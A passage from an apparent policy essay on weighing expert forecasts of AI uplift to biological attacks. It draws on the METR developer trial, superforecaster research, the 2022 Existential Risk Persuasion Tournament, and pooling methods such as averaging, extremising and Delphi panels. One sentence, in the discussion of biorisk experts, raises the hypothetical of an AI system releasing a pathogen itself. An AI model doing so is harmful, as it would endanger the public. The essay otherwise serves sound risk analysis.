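The machine-learning experts included staff of leading AI companies and academics from top computer science departments. Becker and colleagues told them how the trial worked, which projects it covered and how much experience the developers had with AI. They also offered $50 or $100 for accuracy, though they acknowledge that the payment formula didn't strictly reward honest answers. The machine-learning experts still predicted how much AI would help the developers no better than the economists did, so knowing how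 AI systems work gave them no visible advantage.

The developers, who knew their own projects, were closer, but they still expected AI to save them time when it slowed them down. They forecast quite well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. This is the kind of split in skill that Kahneman and Klein describe. After using the tools in the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them time.

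The AI experts may have been thinking of test scores, or of earlier experiments on simple exercises, one of which found that programmers finished 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues found evidence that several features of real work contributed to the slowdown. The projects were old and very large, the models lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better.

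That last finding limits what we can learn from the trial about misuse, because biosecurity experts worry most about beginners. In earlier research on office and programming work, AI has tended to help less experienced people more. The trial is better evidence about the forecasters than about how much AI would help a novice attacker, and it is only one small study.

A follow-up by METR (2026) with AI tools from late 2025 got different results. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that the true gain could be much larger than measured. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, and many now run several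 AI agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task.

The machine-learning experts' 38% may have been about right for a later year, though the follow-up can't confirm that. They erred in the opposite direction from respondents to the biorisk survey, who expected test scores to rise much more slowly than they did. Someone who followed AI closely in early 2025 could easily have been right about the scores and wrong about what they meant for people at work.

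### Where this familiarity earns weight

An AI evaluator's opinion deserves most weight on the uplift ratio, mainly on its upper end. Evaluators can say which steps of a task a model handles well when someone uses it skilfully, whether a test was sound, and whether a published ratio describes an outdated model. If they quote a ratio from a written test, a minister should ask how beginners did when they had to carry out the task themselves, because a trial with novices is better evidence for that part of the estimate than anyone's familiarity with the models.

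Evaluators have no special knowledge of how many people attempt attacks or how often those attempts succeed without AI, and they can't learn from testing a model whether it would encourage more people to try.

Predicting AI progress is a separate skill, and neither the survey nor the trial shows that people who work on AI are better at it than others. Anyone who claims to be good at it should be able to produce dated forecasts, which a minister can check without knowing anything about AI.

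## Forecasting track records

Superforecasters have the best-known records of dated forecasts. They came closest to predicting how unaided beginners would do in the Active Site trial. But they earned most of their reputation on questions about elections, wars and treaties, and a minister needs to know how far their skill extends to bioweapons or AI.

### How people become superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them in elite teams. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) says the project won easily against a field of more than 25,000 forecasters.

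The label "superforecaster" describes past results, some of which will have been luck. If 1,000 people each guess twenty coin tosses, about 20 of them will get fifteen or more right, and in the next round those 20 will average ten. Mellers and colleagues reported that superforecasters instead became more accurate in later years, which suggests real skill, although working in strong teams must have helped too.

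*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) summarises research on what these people do differently. They change their forecasts more often than other people, but by smaller amounts. They use the whole probability scale, saying 37% where most people say 40%. They also pay attention to a question's scope. For example, the chance of a ceasefire within three months should be lower than the chance within six, but a careless forecaster may give the same answer to both. These habits would help anyone converting "attempts per decade" into "attempts per year".

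Forecasting track records are limited by the questions used to build them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are clear-cut in a way that real problems seldom are, and that superforecasters are a small minority of the people who volunteered. The questions also have to resolve soon, usually within two years, so that the best forecasters can be identified. Someone who can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance on such questions may or may not be able to tell 0.1% from 1%.

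### Whether they beat specialists

In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* that the project's top forecasters were about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. People have repeated the figure ever since. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) looked for the research behind the figure and for other studies comparing the two groups.

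The study usually cited for the 30% is an unpublished one by Goldstein and colleagues. The analysts had traded on an internal prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the probability. Their market had an error score of 0.23 (lower is better), and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about a third lower. Leech and Yagudin found several reasons why this doesn't show what people take it to show:

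- The best method pooled thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. The company Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.
- The method gave some people more weight and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups were about equally accurate. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.
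- Goldstein and colleagues picked out the best method after seeing the results, though they reply that several others came within 2% of it.

The analysts may also have been answering questions outside their specialties. In the comments below the review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, says that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been guessing the price of the rouble.

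Leech also went back to Tetlock's 2005 book, a source of the common belief that amateurs match experts. Its main experiment compared two groups of people with doctorates, one forecasting inside their own area and the other outside it. Both did far better than undergraduates. The experiment therefore supports Kahneman and Klein's remark about attentive newspaper readers less than it seems to, and it is no evidence that a generalist without academic training would match the experts.

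After these corrections, very little direct evidence remains. Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. In the best study they found comparing forecasters with experts, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In an unpublished extension of that study, the only comparison of one crowd with another, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin also suspect, with only 33% confidence, that an expert could match the top forecasters with just some basic training and regular forecasting.

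The review took only about two person-weeks, and Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the research in it didn't include superforecasters. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that superforecasters beat experts. Hatch thinks using superforecasters and experts together gives the best results. Ruhl values forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify good experts more reliably than by their doctorates.

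Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports a comparison in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development projects two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters did better at giving ranges that contained the answer. Subject knowledge didn't seem to help the academics judge how uncertain they should be.

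The other is closer to misuse, though no superforecasters took part. Futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that each of various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Added together, their low estimates implied 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates 2.75 and their high estimates 5.4. Apparently only one occurred. Clancy reads this as mild support for the lower figures. The support is only mild because, if attacks happen independently at a steady rate, an expected 2.75 would still produce one or none about 24% of the time. Only the high estimates look clearly wrong, since an expected 5.4 would produce one or none about 3% of the time.

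### The 2022 tournament

The largest direct test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing the other teams' arguments. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

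*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

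By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

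Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules. One was to predict that nothing would change, and the other was to extend the current trend. (The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals did.)

The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. On a rare disaster, the no-change rule scores slightly better than a thoughtful forecaster until the year the disaster happens, and a minister who relied on it would have had no warning. So the choice of questions partly explains the failure to beat the rules.

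### Where experts and superforecasters differed

The two groups scored equally overall, but their scores on AI questions differed widely. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in a mathematics competition.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
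| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, the superforecasters much more. All four depend on how fast language models improved, and counting them as roughly one surprise makes them between 2 and 4 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which is a real but modest advantage for the experts. Multiplying the probabilities in each column instead gives a ratio of about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the results were independent.

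The experts' smaller errors on AI could reflect optimism about their own subject as much as knowledge of it. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them less wrong about AI, which advanced quickly, and more wrong about green technology, which didn't. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

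Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have improved since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey about 2025 in which the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in SaferAI's studies. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI thinks some relied on a general sense that Cybench was hard instead of extending the existing trend, while others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

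### Who the biorisk experts were

People often cite the tournament as evidence of what biosecurity experts think, so it matters who those experts were. Williams counts 14 in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, written with the institute. Eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors, one was a professor and two had advisory roles (some had more than one role). Six worked on health security, but only one worked on synthetic biology and one on bioengineering. Seven of the 14 completed the closing survey.

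They were probably also more worried than their colleagues elsewhere. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritise such risks. The institute agreed in the comments that the panel was likely to be more concerned than, for example, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference. Williams warns against treating the panel as representative of the field. The table gives the medians from the closing survey for the period up to 2100.

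| | Superforecasters (about 75) | Biorisk experts (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disease kills at least 10% of people | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered disease kills at least 10% of people | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural disease causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered disease causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups agreed on how likely a natural disease is to kill a tenth of humanity, where there is some historical evidence. Their estimates differed most, by a factor of 100, on the chance of extinction from an engineered disease, which has no precedent.

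The experts' forecasts of smaller attacks are hard to reconcile with their larger figures for the worst case. Up to 2050, they expected 3.4 biological attacks that would each kill more than 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected two. But the median expert forecast no attacks killing more than 100,000 people, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19, even though the experts were more worried about the worst case. The wording may explain some of this, since a person who thinks such an attack has a one in three chance could still answer "zero" when asked how many there will be. The difference in dates could also matter. Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

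### Accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest, so these results don't give a decision-maker a reason to adopt one view of the risk over another.

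Superforecasters and experts did equally well on the short-range questions, but the experts' median probability of human extinction was six times the superforecasters'. At least one of those medians must be badly wrong, and the short-range scores don't show which.

A good forecasting record may be weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophic risk, because the two tasks may require different abilities. On a two-year question, it usually works well to start from current conditions and adjust a little. That doesn't help much with an event that has never happened and depends on technology nobody has built. The tournament offers some support for this view, since people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk. Many of their answers may have come from a general outlook on how dangerous the world is, and two people with opposite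 outlooks could both be excellent at forecasting next year's energy prices. In a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that nobody knows whether people with short-range skill can also make good long-range forecasts.

The other reading is that the link may exist, but the test was too weak to find it. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck hides correlations. The standard formula is

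observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If skill and beliefs about risk had a correlation of 0.4, and only a tenth of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill, the researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so they would probably have found no significant correlation. On these invented figures, they would need about 340 questions of the same quality before half the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, twice as many as the whole tournament contained.

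A tenth may be too pessimistic, since the questions did separate the participants from the public by a wide margin. Ranking people who are all fairly good is much harder, though, and the 38 questions provide less information than 38 independent ones would, because the AI questions moved together. I would not treat the near-zero correlations as proof that skill is irrelevant.

A weak test also gives no reason to trust one side over the other. Clancy, who wrote before the accuracy results came out, put the chance that the superforecasters are right about catastrophic biology at about three in four, partly because participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. A 2022 paper that Yagudin quotes found that measures of this kind help to identify accurate forecasters. But researchers can check accuracy only on questions that have resolved, so the argument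 still assumes that skill on those questions carries over to long-range ones. Clancy also cited the specialists' thin track record, but the two groups have since proved equally accurate in the tournament.

A forecasting record probably deserves more weight in estimating attempts per year than in estimating the uplift ratio. Attempts per year usually change slowly, which suits people who are good at starting from past rates, though they still need a specialist's help in deciding what to count. Williams reports that the tournament's forecasters disagreed about whether to include failed or suspected attacks, and that most counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, which gave them a starting rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. The uplift ratio depends on how fast AI improves, the subject on which superforecasters' general record is least reassuring.

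### What the 2030 questions may add

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate people over eight years hold different views about existential risk. Even so, eight years is much shorter than the period up to 2100.

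Some of these questions will separate the groups better than others. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome can't favour either group. They differed on the probability that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by then, with medians of 0.25% for superforecasters and 1.22% for experts. If it doesn't happen, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.01, because both groups thought it very unlikely.

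A sharper test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. The result depends on one man's judgment, but it concerns AI, a subject on which the superforecasters have already been too cautious.

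Ministers who must decide about AI models before 2030 could get some evidence sooner from short-range forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding these frequently on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It also says that extending such methods to long-range questions remains an open problem. If biosecurity and security specialists also took part and forecast the results of upcoming uplift trials, the tournaments would show which of them can predict how much AI helps a beginner.

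## Averaging the experts' estimates

A minister who has to decide before such tournaments produce results could use a formula to combine the experts' estimates into one, instead of looking for the best expert. This is called pooling, and the simplest formulas give every expert equal weight. The practice goes back at least to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the average of a crowd's guesses could be more accurate than the individual guesses.

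McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed 53 studies that combined experts' forecasts. They found no consensus on the best formula, and earlier research had found that elaborate methods improve only marginally on a plain average. Only 22 of the 53 studies scored their forecasts with a formal measure, and more than half used fewer than ten experts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. One reason plain averages do so well, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is that more sophisticated methods often overfit, meaning they pick up chance patterns in the data used to build them.

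### Four experts and three kinds of average

The invented virologist, threat analyst, AI evaluator and superforecaster expected 0.006, 0.010, 0.2 and 0.003 successful attacks per year with AI. When such numbers are small, they are nearly the same as the chance of at least one success in a year, so percentages are a convenient shorthand: 0.6%, 1%, 20% and 0.3%. There are three common ways to pool them:

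- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the number of experts: (0.6 + 1 + 20 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 5.5%.
- The geometric mean is the product, reduced by taking the root that matches the number of experts: ⁴√(0.6 × 1 × 20 × 0.3) = 1.4%.
- The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values when the number of experts is even: (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8%.

The arithmetic mean of the four answers is almost seven times their median. A panel's organisers could also pool each component separately and then multiply the pooled values, which changes two of the three results.

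| | Pooled attempts per year | Pooled success without AI | Pooled uplift ratio | Product of the pooled components | Pooled totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.45 | 2.75% | 2.43 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 2.1% | 2.06 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Median | 0.35 | 2.5% | 1.75 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Averaging each component before multiplying lowers the arithmetic mean from 5.5% to 3.0%, because the AI evaluator gave the highest figure for both attempts and uplift. Multiplying first combines those two high figures into one large product, which raises the mean. The geometric mean is the same either way because it involves only multiplication and roots.

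Multiplying each expert's three numbers before averaging across experts is usually safer, because the numbers may depend on one another. The evaluator may be counting every half-hearted attempt by a beginner, while the threat analyst counts only serious plots. Combining the evaluator's many attempts with the analyst's high success rate would then describe a situation that neither expert believes in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns about this, and SaferAI's simulations avoid it by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

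The choice of average also affects how much AI seems to matter. The arithmetic mean of the four experts' totals is 1.3% without AI and 4.2 times higher with it, although three of the four put the uplift ratio at 2 or less. The pooled ratio is so high because the evaluator's estimate makes up 91% of the sum of the four totals with AI, and the evaluator's ratio is 5.

### What each formula assumes

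Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various formulas for combining estimates give exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is exact when the estimates describe equally likely possibilities, only one of which is true. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the American one. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the listener has no idea which the speaker meant, the overall probability of a yes is 55%.

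For the panel, using the arithmetic mean amounts to believing that one of the four experts is right and that each is equally likely to be that expert. The one-in-four chance that the AI evaluator is right contributes 5 of the mean's 5.5 percentage points, so a decision-maker who uses the mean is mostly responding to the most worried expert. Halving the evaluator's estimate would lower the mean to 3.0%, while cutting the superforecaster's a hundredfold would lower it only to 5.4%.

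With the geometric mean, the same proportional change in any expert's estimate has the same effect on the result. Halving any one of the four estimates lowers the result by 16%. If the superforecaster's estimate fell a hundredfold, the result would drop from 1.4% to 0.4%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero, whatever the others estimated. Statisticians usually take the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For this panel that also gives 1.4%.

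The median doesn't change when an extreme answer becomes more extreme, so it would stay at 0.8% even if the AI evaluator said 90% instead of 20%. But when opinions fall into separate clusters, the median depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. Adding two more AI evaluators who also say 20% would raise the median to 10.5%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 3.4%.

These differences are largest for rare events. If four experts put the chance of something at 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, all three methods give 54% or 55%. But the panel's estimates of a rare event differ by a factor of 67, so the average depends mostly on how each method treats the outliers.

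Decisions about rare disasters also depend on low probabilities. A safeguard that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying whenever the probability of the loss is above C ÷ L. If the safeguard costs 2% of the loss, it is worth buying according to the panel's arithmetic mean, but not according to its geometric mean or median. Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50% when there are two estimates, so an official who had two estimates and acted only on events that were more likely than not would never need to choose between them.

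### Going beyond the average

All of these averages lie between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose two analysts both start at even odds, and each finds independent evidence that moves them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence should put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 80%, the same as if only one analyst had found evidence.

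Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always worse than the best possible combination. The usual remedy is extremising, or moving the average further from 50%. Under the model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small move of this kind is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it.

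Extremising can go badly wrong for rare events, because 50% is the wrong starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) recommends bringing in the base rate that everyone accepts, such as a 10% daily chance of rain in Phoenix, Arizona. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence each raise that 10% to 20%. The correct combination multiplies their odds and removes the base rate that both have counted:

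(1/4 × 1/4) ÷ (1/9) = 9/16, or a 36% chance of rain

Pushing the two forecasters' average away from 50% would instead lower it from 20%, even though both had found evidence of rain. Doubling the logarithm of the panel's pooled odds, a strong form of extremising, would likewise lower its estimate from 1.4% to about 0.02%, far below the lowest estimate anyone gave.

Treating experts as independent when they aren't can also lead to large losses. Tammet and colleagues simulated a gambler who repeatedly bets on the combined probability. When the two forecasts described alternative possibilities, a gambler who averaged them had about 64 times the starting money after a hundred rounds, while one who multiplied the odds had lost about four-fifths of it. When the forecasts came from independent evidence, multiplying the odds was the right method, but the gambler who averaged still made money, though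 more slowly. The simulations used only two forecasters and simple, fully specified situations, but they suggest that averaging is safer when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps, as is usually the case with AI uplift.

### Why averages beat individuals

Averaging helps because some of the experts' errors cancel. For any set of estimates of the same quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

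where the spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose two analysts estimate that a country will suffer 4 and 10 attacks of some kind, and the true number is 6. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average estimate is 7, with a squared error of 1, and the spread accounts for the other 9.

By this measure, the average is therefore never worse than a typical panel member's estimate, and it's better whenever the members disagree. But it can easily be worse than the best member's estimate. If the true number of attacks were 2, the average estimate, 7, would be off by 5, while the first analyst's would be off by only 2.

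The two cases differ in whether the analysts' estimates bracket the truth, with one too low and the other too high. When the true number is 6, they bracket it, so averaging cancels part of the error. When it's 2, both are too high. The analysts miss by 2 and 8 attacks, or 5 on average, and the average estimate also misses by 5. Measured in attacks, averaging does no better than picking an analyst at random. Squared error still improves because squaring gives the miss of 8 so much weight.

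Experts' estimates seem to fall on both sides of the truth on many ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### When everyone errs in the same direction

Superforecasters and virologists both overestimated the rate for the group with AI in the Active Site trial. The superforecasters' median forecast was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The two medians missed by 10.8 and 34.8 percentage points, an average of 22.8. Because both were too high, averaging them into a single forecast of 28% also gave a miss of 22.8 points, more than twice that of the superforecasters' median alone.

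A different average wouldn't have helped much. The geometric mean is 25%, and the median of all 77 forecasters was 27%. Chance in the trial doesn't explain the miss either, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which is below the superforecasters' median. A few individuals may have forecast lower rates than these group medians, but too few to bring the pooled figure near the result.

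Overestimates like these are common in research. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on a platform where people predict the results of studies. In the 66 projects that had results, forecasters on average expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was still quite a good predictor of the actual effect. If forecasts of uplift trials behave the same way, a panel's average could indicate which of two trials will find the larger effect, even when it is too high for both.

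But experts have sometimes expected too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts in its 2025 survey expected the AI abilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Within months, OpenAI's o3 reached one of those abilities, matching the top virology team. The average of dates after 2030 is also after 2030, so no form of averaging could have corrected the forecasts.

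The average estimates were therefore wrong in opposite directions on two questions about the same technology. A minister who concluded from the trial that experts exaggerate, and discounted all their estimates, would have made the error about test scores worse. Any correction has to be specific to the kind of question, and it would be rough because there are so few results about AI uplift.

### Equal weight among peers

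Philosophers have also defended equal weights, though more for fairness between judges than because errors cancel out. Adam Elga and David Christensen both argued in 2007 that a person who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's view as much weight as their own. A peer is someone you considered as likely as yourself to be right before you learned that you disagreed.

In Christensen's example, friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and another is confident that it's $45. If the two have been equally reliable in the past, neither has a good reason to assume that the other made the mistake, and both should become much less confident. Elga adds that anyone who always favoured their own answer in such cases could conclude after many disagreements, without checking any answers, that they were the better judge, which would be absurd.

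A similar argument applies to a minister, even though she isn't a party to the dispute over AI uplift. If she has no reason to think one expert more likely to be right than another, giving one of them more weight would be arbitrary.

The weak point of averaging is its assumption that the experts are peers. The virologist and the threat analyst aren't equally likely to be right about how many people attempt attacks. Equal weighting hides this because each expert's total combines numbers they know something about with numbers that are close to guesses. Elga himself thought that people on opposite sides of large, messy disputes seldom regard each other as peers, since they disagree about so many connected matters. People who argue about uplift also argue about tacit knowledge, the value of written tests and the motives of terrorists.

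Another objection, associated with the philosopher Thomas Kelly, is that equal weight ignores how well each person has reasoned. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other forgot the wine, the arithmetic supports the first friend's answer. This is less useful to an outsider, who often can't follow the reasoning, but she may be able to check some of it, such as whether an expert used a yearly rate instead of a rate per decade.

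The experts also share sources, which reduces the value of having many of them. If all the members of a panel are equally accurate and their errors all have the same correlation with one another, then

number of independent experts the panel is worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

where n is the number of members. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of four is worth 1.6 independent experts and a panel of 77 is worth only two. Inviting more people who have read the same few studies adds very little. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the open problems in the field, and a correlation is hard to estimate when the experts' past errors are unknown.

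The formula describes errors that scatter around the truth. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that every member makes, such as assuming that beginners in a laboratory learn as fast as students, however large the panel is. An organiser who wants errors to fall on both sides of the truth should therefore look for people who learned about the subject in different ways, even if some have less impressive qualifications.

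### Structured discussion

Organisers can also try to improve the estimates before pooling them. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Versions differ, but the usual steps are:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questions.
2. Members answer privately and give their reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half, along with the reasons but without names.
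4. Members revise their answers, and those who remain far from the rest explain why.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds, then report the result, often as a median.

Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most senior member and makes it easier to change an answer without embarrassment. But members may never find out that they have understood a question differently.

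The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used for its cybersecurity panels, is a modified Delphi in which members talk to one another. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each member studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: members compare their estimates and argue about the evidence and the meaning of the question.
3. Estimate: each member makes a second private estimate.
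4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates by a formula, so the members never have to agree on a number.

Members give a range and a confidence level with each best guess, as in SaferAI's December study. Organisers usually adjust the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. For example, a member might give a best guess of 2 for an uplift ratio, with a range from 1.5 to 4 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives a range from 1.25 to 5. This method is approximate, but without it two members could give the same range with different levels of confidence.

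*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that its procedure takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. It also assigns superforecasters, who don't share the experts' training, to question the experts' reasons during the discussion.

### Agreement without accuracy

Discussion helps most when it clears up a misunderstanding or brings out evidence that only one member had. It can also make people agree without making their pooled forecast more accurate. Suppose the superforecasters and the virologists had met before the Active Site trial, and each side had moved halfway toward the other, to 28%. The average of the two squared errors would have fallen from 664 to 520, so the typical participant would have become more accurate. But the pooled forecast would still have been 28%, which was wrong by 22.8 points, and the experts' new agreement could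 have given outsiders false confidence in it.

The average may also move towards the estimate of the most persuasive speaker, who may not be the best informed. It is also hard to tell how much of the forecasters' agreement about outbreak risk after the trial came from evidence, because Parry and colleagues had shown them one another's forecasts along with the results.

An organiser can test whether panel members are thinking for themselves by planting errors. SaferAI gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities to check, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. That's encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he was checking figures for attacks without AI, which can be compared with some data. A panel judging how much an imagined future model would help a criminal has much less evidence to go on, and its members may find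 it harder to resist a confident colleague.

A group can publish its members' private estimates from before the discussion alongside the final ones, so that readers see how far people moved and toward whom. If members give a reason for each change, readers can also tell whether someone learned a fact or only noticed that they were in a minority.

### When to keep the spread

A single number is good enough when the experts' estimates all lead to the same decision. If every member of a panel puts a risk at between 3% and 8%, and a safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 2%, nobody needs to settle which of them is right. A single number is also hard to avoid when a government has to divide a budget among dozens of risks. The arithmetic mean is then the natural choice if you think the experts are equally likely to be right, because the expected loss is the average of the losses each expert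 expects.

A single number summarizes the example panel poorly. Three of its members put the risk at 1% or less and one put it at 20%, so the arithmetic mean of 5.5% is far from every estimate. An average across the two camps at SaferAI's March workshop would have been just as misleading. In such cases, a report should give every estimate, labelled with the expert's background and split into components.

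Reporting only the range of best guesses isn't enough either, because it leaves out each expert's uncertainty. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call for modellers to report uncertainty explicitly and to account for dependencies between the steps of an attack, which they say published work tends to overlook. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so they probably understate the total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. It recommends modelling such extreme cases separately.

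The spread can also show whether to pay for more evidence. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the attack completely and costs 2% of the loss every year, and the minister thinks each of the four experts equally likely to be right. Buying it costs 2 for every 100 of possible loss, and doing without it costs 5.5 on average, so she should buy it. But if she could find out which expert was right, she would buy it only in the evaluator's case, and her average cost would fall to

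(0.6 + 1 + 2 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.98

Learning the answer would therefore save her about 1% of the possible loss, or half the yearly price of the safeguard. A real study would be worth less because it would settle only part of the question. Someone who saw only the 5.5% figure couldn't tell that such a study was worth paying for.

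## Deferring to the most relevant specialty

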